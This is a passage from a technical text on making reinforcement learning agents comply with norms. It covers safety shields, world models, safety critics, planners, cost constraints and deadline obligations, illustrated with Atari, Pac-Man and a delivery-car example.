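With H = 5, Giacobbe and colleagues tested the shield on two agents, a deep Q-network and a newer variant called IQN. Without further training, both satisfied all the properties that the paper calls *shallow*. A property is shallow if the agent could always have avoided a violation by acting differently at most ten frames (individual screen images) earlier. However, the deep Q-network violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, with or without the shield, and IQN violated 21.

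The paper's introduction gives three steps as the lookahead bound that repaired the simple properties, but the reported experiments used five. Both figures can be right if three steps were enough. Atari agents commonly repeat each action for about four frames, so three steps would last about 12 frames and cover the ten that define a shallow property. Five is the more reliable figure because it was used in the reported tests.

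The shielded agents scored only slightly higher on average than the unshielded ones. Giacobbe and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had not removed the violations because avoiding them earned little extra reward.

### How far ahead is far enough

In Assault, the player's gun overheats after too many shots in quick succession, and the player loses a life. All the agents let this happen. Holding fire is safe even in the last frame before the gun overheats, so a shield needs to look only one step ahead.

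In Bowling, one property forbids missing all the pins. The ball misses hundreds of frames after the throw, so a five-step search at the moment of the throw finds no violation.

The shield's horizon H must be at least d, the number of steps from the last state in which the agent could still avoid the violation to the violation itself. For the gun d is 1, and for the delivery car it is 3, because the car's last chance to avoid the private road is at J.

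Searching every path soon becomes impossible as H grows. The console has 18 actions, which gives up to 18ᴴ paths.

| Steps ahead (H) | Paths, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18 |
| 3 | 5,832 |
| 5 | 1,889,568 |
| 10 | about 3.6 trillion |
| 100 | more than 10¹²⁵ |

The search is usually much shorter than this, because the shield tries the agent's own choices first and stops when it finds a safe path. It also stores unsafe paths from one move to the next. The worst case arises when most paths are unsafe, which is also when the agent most needs the shield.

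Trying each action once and letting the agent's own policy make the later choices takes less computation. In a deterministic game, this means simulating 18 paths at any horizon. But the shield will block an action if the policy would act unsafely later, even if a safe continuation exists.

### Learning the simulator

Most environments outside games have no exact simulator, but an agent can learn an approximate one. Goodall and Belardinelli, whose shield estimates the risk under the agent's current policy, used DreamerV3, a *world model* made of neural networks that learn to predict what happens next. One network compresses the screen image into a short code, and others predict the next code from the current code and the action. The model can therefore simulate further play without generating images.

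Goodall and Belardinelli added a network that predicts a cost, which is 0 for a safe state and a fixed amount C for a violation. Training the network requires somebody to label the unsafe states the agent encounters. Goodall and Belardinelli took these labels from the 2021 study.

Before each move, the shield simulates 15 steps, starting with the proposed action and continuing with the agent's policy. It does this 512 times, which takes 7,680 predicted steps. Looking twice as far ahead would only double that number. The agent may take the action if at least 99% of the simulated paths are safe. Otherwise, a backup policy, which the agent has trained to minimize cost, chooses the move.

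The norm in these experiments allowed a risk of 10%. The shield uses a threshold of 99% instead of 90% to leave a margin for error in its estimate. It would therefore block the lane at J, even though the lane's true risk of 10% is just within the limit.

### How prediction errors build up

Part of the error comes from the limited number of runs. If the simulator is exact, Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the estimate is within ε of the true probability, except with probability δ, as long as the number of runs m satisfies

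m ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

With ε = 0.09, as in their experiments, 512 runs bring δ down to about 1 in 2,000.

More simulated runs do not correct errors in the model. Suppose the delivery car has driven the lane five times. There is a 59% chance that it has always found the gate open. If it has, a model based only on those trips will predict an open gate every time, and a million simulated runs would not reveal the risk.

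Model errors also accumulate, because each simulated step starts from the state the model predicted in the previous one. If a model assigns up to 1% of the probability to the wrong next states at every step, its estimate of the risk can be off by up to 15 percentage points over 15 steps and 30 over 30 steps.

Goodall and Belardinelli's proof therefore requires a learned model's error to be at most ε/n per step when the shield looks n steps ahead. With ε = 0.09 and n = 30, that is 0.3%. They also derive how much experience is enough to guarantee this accuracy when the model is a table of counts. On a grid where each of four actions has four possible results, their formula gives more than 11 million tries of each action in each square for 95% confidence. A model may well be accurate enough much sooner, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. They have no comparable figure for DreamerV3, whose training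 is designed to reduce the error but doesn't establish how small it has become.

### Adding a safety critic to the end of a short path

To look beyond 15 steps without simulating more of them, the shield uses a safety critic, a learned function that estimates the cost still to come after the last simulated state. Here the critic learns from experience simulated in the world model. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023), an earlier version of the work, explains the benefit with the robot near the acid vats. Once a critic has learned to assign a high cost to squares on the conveyor belt, the robot can avoid the belt while looking only two squares ahead.

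For each simulated path, the shield adds the costs along the path to the critic's estimate for its end. A violation t steps ahead contributes C × γᵗ⁻¹, where γ is the discount factor. A violation within 30 steps therefore contributes at least C × γ²⁹, so the shield counts a path as safe if its total is below that amount. This extends the horizon from 15 steps to 30.

The extension is inexact because the critic's estimate is an average. With C = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is about 0.75. If a path ends in a state with a 70% chance of an immediate violation, even a perfectly accurate critic adds only 0.7 for that violation, so the path can still count as safe. The shield may detect the danger later, when the agent is close enough for the simulated steps to reach it.

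Goodall and Belardinelli trained agents on five Atari games for 10 million moves each. The table compares DreamerV3 with and without the shield.

| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Best score without shield | Best score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
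| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

Violations fell by 21% to 97%, and scores rose or stayed about the same. Goodall and Belardinelli think the scores benefited because a violation in these games usually hurts the player anyway, which would not be true of a norm such as the ban on eating ghosts. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

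Enduro, a racing game in which the norm forbids crashing, is the exception to the shield's success. In this game, two unshielded model-free agents, IQN (129,012 violations) and Rainbow (108,000), had fewer violations than the shielded agent. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that DreamerV3 may suit Enduro less well, but they don't have a firm explanation.

Many violations remain. The agent, the world model and the critic all start untrained, so the shield can guarantee little early in training, and it needs examples of violations before it can predict them.

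### Later work on models and horizons

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that uses learned transition probabilities and updates as the agent gathers data. A randomly moving opponent took more data to learn than fixed obstacles did. Once the agent had found a mediocre route, the shield could rate it as safer than less explored places and keep the agent on it, even when a safer route might have existed. A delivery car with such a shield might keep taking the detour forever, even in a town where the gate is always open.

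A shield can treat unexplored places more sensibly if the model's predictions come with estimates of their uncertainty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) combines a shield with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches a margin of error to each prediction.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) presents a shield for agents that combine Q-learning with a model. When several actions are safe, many shields pick one at random or fall back on a fixed controller. This shield instead simulates safe continuations and uses the results to adjust the action values near the present state. In grid worlds, even short simulations could be enough to find the best path. This result is about choosing among safe paths, so it doesn't mean that a short horizon is enough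 to avoid every violation.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) checks whole *options*, which are manoeuvres lasting several steps, such as driving to the next junction. A critic learns from one-step safety estimates how likely an option is to finish safely. This does not require a complete model. In a simulated city, it made training considerably safer than checking each step separately, without hurting performance. The critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) similarly predicts whether a system will stay safe over the next H steps, and a filter then changes the proposed action as little as possible.

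### Repairing a policy with a planner

A designer may know what can happen in an environment without knowing how likely it is. Adam and Eiter use a planner to repair a trained policy, and their model needs no probabilities. It gives the set of possible next states for each state and action. The designer writes the model in answer set programming, a language in which a program consists of logical rules and a solver finds the combinations of facts that satisfy them.

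One of their test environments is a game called Gardener, in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a target. A norm added after training forbids killing plants or frogs, which the agent does by stepping on them. The rules specify where the walls and plants are, how each move changes the agent's position, and that a frog can move in any of four directions.

The planner looks for a sequence of k actions that avoids violations however the frogs move. If several plans are equally good, it chooses the one closest to the trained policy's preferences. In their experiments, Adam and Eiter let the planner weigh violations against these preferences, giving violations more weight. An agent that insisted on perfect compliance could get stuck when no violation-free plan existed.

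By their definition, planning begins after a violation, and the repair covers only what comes next. In the experiments, they assume that a violation has already occurred, so the planner runs from the start. It normally makes a new plan at every move. When it carried out two steps of each plan before replanning, the average computing time fell by roughly half, and compliance was not much worse.

To save more time, the planner includes only the part of the grid within r cells of the agent. The agent and a frog can each move one cell per step, so nothing outside this window can matter for the next r/2 steps.

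The table shows average results on 100-by-100 grids with 250 plants and 250 frogs.

| Planner | Plants killed | Frogs killed | Average time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 2.80 | 0.05 s |
| r = 3, k = 1 | 2.02 | 1.24 | 0.28 s |
| r = 3, k = 4 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.47 s |
| r = 3, k = 6 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 1.44 s |
| r = 5, k = 6 | 1.02 | 0.66 | 6.53 s |

Most of the benefit came from the first four steps. The larger window made planning more than four times slower and did not improve compliance.

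In Pac-Man, looking one step ahead (k = 1) removed most violations. Adam and Eiter note that their method with k = 1 is essentially the normative supervisor. In the 20-by-11 maze, the hungry agent ate about 1.65 ghosts per game without a planner, 0.05 with k = 1 and 0.02 with k = 6 (r = 3 for both values of k). A longer horizon made more difference to winning than to violations. In a larger maze with four ghosts, the share of games won was 81% without a planner, 78% with k = 1 and 88% with k = 6 (r = 5 for both values of k). Computing a plan took at most 54 milliseconds on average.

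Adam and Eiter also tested the planner on a network router that can store 18 data packages. The router had to discard news within 10 time steps and keep government content for at least 20. Over five simulated scenarios, a three-step planner cut violations of the news rule from 5,290 to 370 and violations of the government rule from 287 to 88. All 88 occurred in one scenario, where some violations were unavoidable because the router had no room to keep all the government content that arrived.

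*OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) extends these repairs to agents with neural networks and integrates them into the agent's policy. The method needs the same kind of handwritten model. Neufeld and colleagues point out that the planning makes each training step considerably slower. Both methods handle only norms that apply continuously, such as "never eat a ghost".

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reported that the new method did better than the original repairs in Pac-Man. The "vegetarian" norm in these tests allows the agent to eat the blue ghost but not the other one.

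| Norm | Method | Games won | Average score | Violations per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | original repairs | 88% | 793 | 0.19 |
| Vegan | OFTEN-DEEPRL | 89% | 825 | 0.06 |
| Vegetarian | original repairs | 74% | 900 | 0.05 |
| Vegetarian | OFTEN-DEEPRL | 88% | 1,139 | 0.03 |

This fits the earlier evidence that an agent does better if it learns with the norm in force. In a 2026 comparison, though, model-free agents mostly did even better.

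### Choosing a horizon and a model

A good way to choose the horizon is to use recorded violations. For each one, the designer finds the last state in which another action would have avoided it and counts the steps from that state to the violation. If nearly all the counts are below five, a short search is enough. If they are in the hundreds, as in Bowling, searching every path is infeasible. The designer then needs a safety critic, a simulation that follows the agent's own policy, or a ban on the early action, like the ban on taking the lane at J.

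With a learned model, accuracy also limits the horizon. If the model can be wrong by α at each step and the designer tolerates a total error of ε, simulated paths should be no longer than ε/α steps. For example, an error of 1% per step and a tolerance of 9% allow nine steps. The time available for planning limits the horizon too. The Gardener planner needed 1.44 seconds to look six steps ahead, and a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers 20 metres in that time.

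An exact simulator is the best model if one exists and can return to a saved state. The emulator was exact and could do this, but a driving simulator may differ from real roads in ways that matter for the norm. Handwritten rules suit an environment whose possible events are well known, even if their probabilities are not. But planning for every possible event can make the agent too cautious, and rules that omit an event can make the plan unsafe.

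In Schmitt's (2025) *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP-Planning on RL-Training for the FrozenLake and Extensions*, an agent had to cross a slippery frozen lake while another figure moved around on it. The planner's model treated the outcome of every move as certain and left out the other figure's movements. Planning sped up learning, but the agent had trouble with moving obstacles, and it could break a norm even when its plan complied. A model for enforcing norms can leave out a lot, but it has to include any moving object that could cause a violation.

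If there is no simulator and nobody can write reliable rules, the agent has to learn a model. This is acceptable where violations during training do little harm, as in a game, but where they are dangerous, the agent should not begin with an untrained model. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest starting from recorded or expert data, though they have not tested this. The data would have to include some violations or near misses, because a model trained only on uneventful trips would fail to predict them, like the car that had always found the gate open.

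## Learning to avoid outcomes without a model

Each method of looking ahead described so far needs a model, whether that is a table of probabilities, a simulator or a set of handwritten rules. A model-free agent can also learn on its own to comply with norms about outcomes. Q-learning carries the effect of distant rewards back to early choices, and it does the same with a penalty for reaching a forbidden state. However, the agent usually has to break the norm to learn about the penalty.

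### How a penalty travels back

Suppose the delivery car loses C extra points whenever it arrives on the private road. Each move still costs one point, and there is no discounting. The correct action values are now:

- L2, drive on: −1 − 0.1 × C
- L1, drive on: −2 − 0.1 × C
- J, take the lane: −3 − 0.1 × C
- J, take the detour: −8

The car prefers the detour if 3 + 0.1 × C is greater than 8, so the penalty has to exceed 50 points. With a penalty of 100, the lane is worth −13.

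The car's entries approach these values as it drives. Suppose the gate has been open on every trip so far, and the entries are −1 for L2, −2 for L1 and −3 for the lane at J. The learning rate is 0.1. The first time the gate is shut, the target for L2 is −101, and the entry drops from −1 to −11. On the next trip, the entry for L1 falls from −2 to −3. On the trip after that, the entry for the lane at J falls from −3 to −3.1.

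Every trip with an open gate moves the entry for L2 back towards −1, so at this learning rate a single violation is not enough to make the car avoid the lane. If many such cars kept driving through the lane, their average entry for it would fall below −8 after 27 trips. By then, the average car would have been on the private road 2.7 times. A larger penalty or a higher learning rate would reduce this number, but no penalty would stop a car from preferring the lane if it had never found the gate shut.

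Once the entry for the lane is close to −13, it works as a stored prediction. At J the car looks up two numbers and takes the detour, much as a shield looks up an entry that somebody computed from the gate's probability. The number is less informative than a model, though, because a lane that is ten moves longer and has no gate could also have a value of −13. Neufeld notes that an agent's learned values retain nothing about the norms except how likely the agent is to violate them from a given point.

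Discounting weakens the stored prediction. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 that arrives 300 steps after the decision counts as only about 5. This affects norms like the one in Bowling, where the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw.

### Choosing the penalty

The figure of 50 comes from dividing what compliance costs the car, 5 points, by the risk it removes, 0.1:

penalty > (reward lost by complying) ÷ (reduction in violation probability)

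If the gate were shut one time in 100, the penalty would have to exceed 500 to keep the car out of the lane. With a penalty of 100, the car would take the lane every time and occasionally incur the penalty. To choose the penalty, the designer needs some idea of the smallest risk that the car should avoid.

In the 2022 paper, Neufeld avoids this problem by having the agent learn two sets of action values, one from the task reward and one from violations alone. In each state, the agent first finds the actions with the best violation value, then takes the one among them with the highest task value. If each violation carries a penalty of 1, the car's violation values at J are −0.1 for the lane and 0 for the detour, so it takes the detour. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies comply best, since changing it multiplies all violation values by the same factor.

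With this strict order, however, no amount of reward can justify any risk. When Neufeld tried the method in the larger maze with two ghosts, Pac-Man stayed at its starting position, where it could not violate the norm. Another agent, which added the two values with a fixed weight, played well, but the weight brings back the problem of deciding how much reward a violation is worth.

### Safety critics

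A safety critic doesn't need a world model. It can learn the violation probability of an action directly from the agent's own moves. After a move from s to s′, it corrects its estimate p̂(s, a) in the same way that Q-learning corrects an action value:

new p̂(s, a) = old p̂(s, a) + α × (target − old p̂(s, a))

The target is

- 1 if s′ is in B;
- 0 if the trip ends at s′ without a violation;
- otherwise γ × p̂(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent's policy takes next.

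This is the same recursion as for a known environment, with two changes. It uses the observed next state instead of a sum over all possible next states, and the action the agent takes next instead of the safest one.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) points out that if γ = 1 and an episode ends at the first violation, the correct estimate is exactly the probability of a future violation. For the car, this gives 0.1 at L2, at L1 and for the lane at J. With γ = 0.9, the estimates would be 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. A filter that blocks every action with an estimate above 0.09 would let the car into the lane and block it only at L2, where the car has no alternative.

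*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) uses a critic as a filter of this kind, which makes it a shield that needs no model. Thananjeyan and colleagues instead train two policies. One pursues the task, and the other takes over and tries to reduce the risk when the critic's risk estimate for the proposed action is too high. They then train the task policy as if its own proposed action had led to what happened, so that it doesn't keep proposing that action. This method traded off successes against violations 2 to 20 times as efficiently as the next best method in six simulated environments, and 3 times as efficiently on a physical robot.

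A critic's estimates, like a shield's values, depend on what the agent does later. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that a critic trained on all of the agent's experience can become too pessimistic. The agent behaves recklessly early in training, so even a careful action may have led to a bad outcome because of what the agent did next. They therefore train the critic on how the agent behaves when the critic is filtering its actions.

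The estimates may not be real probabilities. *EigenSafe* (2025) criticizes two common families of learned critics because their scores do not inherently correspond to the probability of staying safe. With such a critic, a designer can't implement a limit of 10% just by setting the threshold to 0.1. Some methods add a margin for error, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* does in its definition of the safe set. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a critic to give cautious estimates and derive an upper bound on the likelihood of a catastrophic failure at every training iteration. They also describe a trade-off in which more safety slows the policy's improvement.

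### Limits on average cost

Instead of setting a penalty or a threshold for each action, a designer can give every violation a cost and limit the expected total. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those with

expected total cost ≤ d

Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. It permits violations as long as the average stays within the limit. Suppose each arrival on the private road counts as 1 toward the average and d is 0.05. The car's best policy is to toss a coin at J and take the lane half the time. It then needs 5.5 moves on average and ends up on the private road on one trip in twenty. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a similar example in which, half the time, the best permitted policy takes an action that counts toward the limit. A shield that always blocked this action would rule out that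 policy.

If an episode continues after a violation, different distributions of violations can also have the same average. A limit of one violation per trip on average allows one on every trip, or a hundred on one trip in a hundred. A norm that forbids an outcome entirely corresponds to d = 0.

The usual way to meet such a limit is a *Lagrangian* method, which adjusts the penalty automatically during training:

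new penalty = old penalty + step size × (average cost − d)

The penalty rises while the agent violates the norm too often and falls while it violates the norm less often than the limit allows. For the car with d = 0.05, the penalty balances at 50, where the lane and the detour have equal value. A car that always takes the action with the higher value would switch back and forth between the two routes instead of mixing them. The designer doesn't have to guess the penalty, but the method tries penalties that are too low before it finds the right one, so the agent can exceed the limit during training.

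ProSh is an attempt to keep the agent within the limit while it learns. It gives the agent a risk allowance, like the one in the model-based shields, but relies on a learned critic to estimate how much cost is unavoidable after each action. If the agent's plan would exceed its allowance, the shield mixes in the action that the critic rates as safest. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that

expected cost ≤ allowance + 2Δ ÷ (1 − γ)

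where Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action. With γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.01 adds 2 to the bound. At the start of training the error may be large, so the bound then guarantees very little.

The method did much better in tests than the bound suggests. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tried it on six simulated robot tasks with cost limits of 5 or 10. It stayed within the limit throughout training on the two running tasks, and after a few steps on two tasks that involved driving in circles. On the other two, which required reaching a goal while avoiding hazards, its average cost was below the limit, but some runs were not clearly within it. Three of the five comparison methods, including a Lagrangian one, exceeded the limit on all six tasks. Only one was consistently safe, and it earned almost no reward on the two goal tasks. Each method had only three training runs per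 task. The limits were well above zero, so an agent that counts as safe in these tests may still have incurred some cost in every episode.

*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) reports a violation probability of exactly zero for its final policies on a grid world and a driving task, while two earlier methods had high violation probabilities and reached the goal less often. Both environments contain an emergency action that can keep the agent safe indefinitely. Such an action makes safety easier to achieve for a filter as well as for a learned policy, but a car at L2 doesn't have one.

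### The first violation

With all these methods, the car has to violate the norm at least once before it can learn to avoid doing so. Until the car first finds the gate shut, its record of the lane consists of quick, successful deliveries, just as it would if the gate were always open. The first violation takes 10 trips through the lane on average, and the size of the penalty has no effect on the car until then. Keeping separate violation values doesn't help, because they start at 0 for both routes, so the car chooses by task reward and takes the lane. If the gate were shut one time in a thousand, the first violation would take a thousand trips on average.

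A designer can make the car cautious by giving the lane a very low initial value. The car then never enters the lane, even in a town without a gate, where avoiding it wastes five moves on every trip. As the example of the two towns showed, no checker can be right in both towns without information about what follows the action.

Gathering that information by trial takes many trips, even when nothing goes wrong. To be 95% confident that a lane's risk is below 1%, the car needs 299 trips through it without a violation. If the norm allows only a risk of one in a million, it needs about 3 million. And if the risk is higher than the norm allows, the car breaks the limit on every trip, even when it finds the gate open.

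A model-free agent can learn to comply with outcome-dependent norms about as well as its experience allows, but it can't be relied on to comply from the first trip. The same is true of an agent that learns a model from its own trips. Reliable compliance from the first trip depends on whether the agent starts with information about consequences or has to collect it.

Srinivasan and colleagues remark that safety and learning seem to be at odds, because an agent must visit unsafe states to learn to be safe. This is true if the agent can learn only from its own experience. Otherwise, someone or something else can visit the unsafe states, or a person can describe them.

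### Whose foresight the agent uses

The most direct substitute is a log of other agents' violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues train their critic on such data before the agent starts its task. The examples only have to show ways of breaking the constraint, not success at the task. They can come from the robot's earlier work or from a person who deliberately demonstrates violations under controlled conditions. In a maze where the agent must not touch the walls, the data contain a few controlled collisions. The delivery car could use the records of older cars that committed violations when they found the gate shut. If a person stages the examples instead, the agent depends on that person to think of what can go wrong.

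Srinivasan and colleagues first have the agent practise in an environment where failures are tolerable, such as a simulation or a setting where a robot moves slowly, and train a critic there. The critic then restricts the agent while it learns a new task. In tests with simulated navigation, a four-legged robot and a robotic hand, this substantially reduced incidents such as falls and dropped objects. The agent relies on whoever chose the practice environment to include the right hazards. If the simulated town has no gate, the critic will rate the lane as safe. When the practice environment is a simulator, somebody has had to build a model, even though the learning algorithm doesn't use one.

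An agent can learn to comply from demonstrations of good behaviour without anyone violating the norm. If every experienced driver takes the detour at J, a car that copies them will comply from its first trip. The car relies on the drivers' foresight, and their behaviour alone doesn't show why they avoid the lane. As in the supermarket experiment, the car may also avoid many things that no norm forbids.

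A warning signal tells the agent about danger before the violation happens. Ascari and colleagues, whose critic rates whole manoeuvres, get this signal from a short handwritten program that estimates how likely the next step is to be safe, given what sensors detect in the neighbouring squares. The critic's target, slightly simplified, is

safety of this step × estimated safety of the rest of the manoeuvre

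If the manoeuvre has ended, the second factor is 1. Suppose a program gave driving on at L2 a safety of 0.9. The car could then learn from trips on which the gate was open, without a single violation, that the whole lane has a safety of 0.9. But somebody would have to supply the 0.9, which is the one number in the model that matters here. That person would not need to know that the lane leads to L2, because the car would learn that by driving.

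Ascari and colleagues ran their experiments with exact sensors. On a large map, an agent whose critic learned during training had 87% fewer violations than one that chose among the same manoeuvres without a shield, and 83% fewer than one with a Lagrangian penalty. An agent with a pretrained critic had almost none. On a smaller map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of being forced to repeat its previous move, so it could fail to brake in time. There, compared with a shield that checked only the next step, the critic that learned during training reduced violations by 75% and the pretrained critic by 98%.

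The two critics again differ because of when they learned. A critic can learn about these manoeuvres from data collected under any policy, because each manoeuvre always unfolds the same way once the agent has chosen it. This avoids the pessimism that Srinivasan and colleagues describe and makes pretraining easy, but any violations during pretraining are still real, even if nobody counts them later.

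Finally, an agent can generalize from similar states. A car that has found a shut gate at the end of one lane may learn to avoid other lanes that look the same. How well this works depends on which features of a state the designer or the neural network treats as relevant. In Neufeld's larger maze, the agent's main information about ghosts was how many were within one step. When a new norm permitted Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones, an agent trained with penalties went on avoiding both and ate about 18 blue ghosts in 1,000 games. After Neufeld replaced the count with one feature for each colour, the retrained agent ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones. Poor generalization made the agent too cautious here, but under a different norm it could equally have led it to treat a dangerous state as harmless.

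### Penalties together with a filter

In Neufeld's small maze, Pac-Man played badly with the filter alone and still committed some violations with penalties alone. With both, it won 86.3% of its games and ate almost no ghosts. Neufeld trained two agents with penalties, one using strict priorities and the other a weighted sum. Both learned the same policy, so the result doesn't seem to depend on how the agent combined its two values.

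Penalties and the filter complement each other because they work at different points. Penalties influence early decisions, when the agent can still choose a different route. But the agent learns its values from experience, so in positions it rarely met during training, it may still take a forbidden action that it could easily have avoided. The filter removes such actions regardless of what the agent has learned, but only when the violation is one move away.

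In the larger maze with two ghosts, Neufeld trained the agents on 300 games and tested them on 1,000.

| Training | Filter | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | off | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1,669 |
| With penalties | off | 91.9% | 1,228 | 34 |
| Task reward only | on | 91.1% | 1,216 | 43 |
| With penalties | on | 90.4% | 1,204 | 21 |

Here penalties alone did about as well as the filter alone. Neufeld suggests that the agent had learned to avoid some of the corridors where two scared ghosts could trap it. Using both led to half as many violations as the filter alone, a difference that is probably not due to chance. The advantage over penalties alone is less certain because the numbers are so small.

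A filter can also override useful behavior that an agent has learned. In one version of the merchant game, the merchant can either enter an avoidable bandit area or stay out and later have to cross two others. Neufeld's agent, trained on penalties, entered the first area and so committed one violation instead of two. A filter that blocks every avoidable step into a bandit area would have forced it to take the route with two violations.

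### Making a norm stop applying

An agent that learns from penalties looks for any way to avoid them, and many norms have exceptions. Alcaraz calls it *norm avoidance* when an agent brings about an exception to a norm so that it can do what the norm would otherwise forbid. For example, Alcaraz attributes the rise in dog adoptions during COVID-19 lockdowns partly to people who wanted permission to go outside.

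In one example from the thesis, a driverless tram must not exceed the speed limit unless it is behind schedule. The tram earns more by carrying more passengers, so it waits at a stop until it is late and then speeds. A filter would not block any of this, because waiting is allowed, and so is speeding once the tram is late. Penalties don't help either, because the tram never commits a violation. The speed norm is action-local, but whether the tram violates "do not make yourself late in order to speed" depends on what the waiting leads to.

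Alcaraz's remedy is to have the agent learn additional action values, one of which estimates whether an action will lead to a state where the norm no longer applies. This value works like a safety critic, but it predicts reaching the exception instead of a forbidden state. The update passes back the worst value along the route instead of the sum, because a sum would give an agent more blame just for taking a longer route after the exception began.

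The agent counts as responsible for an exception if it could have taken another action with a better value. Another set of action values covers acts that the norm would normally forbid and that are allowed only by an exception the agent is responsible for. Alcaraz tested three agents that prioritize these values in different orders, and compared them with the policy that earns the most reward.

| What the agent considers, in order of priority | Cases right, out of 6 |
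|---|---|
| Reward only | 1 |
| Violations; use of its own exceptions; reward | 4 |
| Violations; use of its own exceptions; goals reached; use of any exception; reward | 5 |
| The same, but excusing exceptions that arose on a compliant route to another goal | 6 |

The agent in the second row fails when an obstacle blocks a road and driving on the pavement is therefore allowed. It didn't create this exception, so it drives on the pavement even though it could take a longer route by road. The agent in the third row takes the longer route.

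In the last case, a household agent may buy electricity from the national grid only if it has used less than its ideal amount from a shared pool. It uses less because it gives some to its neighbours. Alcaraz thinks it should then be free to buy from the grid, and only the agent in the last row does so. Alcaraz accepts that others may disagree, and by their judgement the agent in the third row gets all six cases right.

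The six cases are tiny, deterministic environments that Alcaraz designed to cover the possible combinations of conditions, so the perfect score shows mainly that the method can express these judgements. In an uncertain environment, learned values are rarely exactly equal, so a small estimation error could make an agent count as responsible for an exception. Alcaraz suggests allowing a tolerance when comparing actions, but did not test this in the six cases. The methods also don't cover agents that cooperate, such as two trams that take turns making each other late.

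## Norms with deadlines

The penalties described so far are for doing something forbidden. A deadline obligation instead requires the agent to achieve something before a stated point, such as returning a library book within two weeks. The agent violates the obligation by failing to achieve it in time.

Suppose the delivery car has to deliver its parcel within five moves. The detour takes eight, so once the car chooses it at J, the parcel will be late. But the car doesn't break the norm with that move or any of the next three. It breaks the norm at D5, when the fifth move ends with the parcel still on board. The fifth move is no worse than the ones before it, and blocking it would not get the parcel delivered. The car could have avoided the violation only at J.

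The forbidden states B are those in which the deadline has arrived and the task is not done. As with the library book, a checker needs a record to count the moves and a prediction to flag the detour at J.

Neufeld and colleagues call such a norm an *achievement obligation*. They contrast it with a *maintenance obligation*, which requires something to stay true until a deadline. "Never eat a ghost" is a maintenance obligation that lasts for the whole game. An agent violates it as soon as it eats a ghost, so the penalty comes soon after the moves that led to the violation. The penalty for violating an achievement obligation can't come before the deadline, even if the agent made its mistake much earlier.

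### An automaton for a hungry Pac-Man

Neufeld and colleagues (2026) test a norm that requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. The score starts at 0. As in the earlier maze, Pac-Man gains 10 points for each food pellet and 200 for a ghost, and loses 1 for each move.

They describe the violation with a temporal logic formula that means "at some point the score is 0, and from then on Pac-Man eats no ghost until the score reaches 100". A standard procedure converts such formulas into norm automata. The automaton for this norm needs three states.

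| Current state | What happens | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| idle | the score is 0 | pending |
| pending | Pac-Man eats a ghost | idle |
| pending | the score reaches 100 and Pac-Man has eaten no ghost | violated |
| pending | neither | pending |
| violated | the agent receives the penalty | idle |

The program has to check whether a ghost has been eaten before it checks the score. Eating a ghost adds 200 points, which takes the score past 100 in the same move, so if the program checked the score first, it would count eating a ghost just in time as a violation.

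Here are two invented games that are identical for the first eight moves.

| Moves made | First game | Score | Automaton | Second game | Score | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 0 | pending | start | 0 | pending |
| 8 | 8 food pellets eaten | 72 | pending | 8 food pellets eaten | 72 | pending |
| 11 | 3 more food pellets | 99 | pending | power pellet, reached by an empty passage | 69 | pending |
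| 12 | 1 more food pellet | 108 | violated | chasing a ghost | 68 | pending |
| 15 | 3 more food pellets | 135 | idle | ghost eaten | 265 | idle |

The games diverge at the choice after the eighth move, when the automaton is in the state "pending" in both. It would also be in that state if both power pellets were at the far end of the maze and Pac-Man could not reach one in time. The automaton records that Pac-Man still has to eat a ghost, but not which way to turn.

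Neufeld and colleagues give the agent's network one extra input for each automaton state, set to 1 for the current state and 0 for the others. The current state is the memory state m of a history-dependent norm, and the automaton's table is the update rule u. The agent needs this memory if, for example, it must eat exactly one ghost. It should then pursue a scared ghost in the next cell if it has not yet eaten a ghost, but avoid it otherwise. If the agent received only the positions in the maze, it would have to treat both cases the same way.

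In these experiments, the agent's prediction comes from its learned values, as the penalty for missed deadlines gradually affects its earlier choices.

A score is an unusual deadline because Pac-Man has some control over when it arrives. At 99 points, Pac-Man can lower its score by standing still or walking through empty passages. Until Pac-Man has eaten a ghost, a filter with access to the automaton's state could block every food pellet that would bring the score to 100. This would rule out violations, but Pac-Man might never finish the game. A filter can't delay a deadline such as sunset.

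### Restraining bolts

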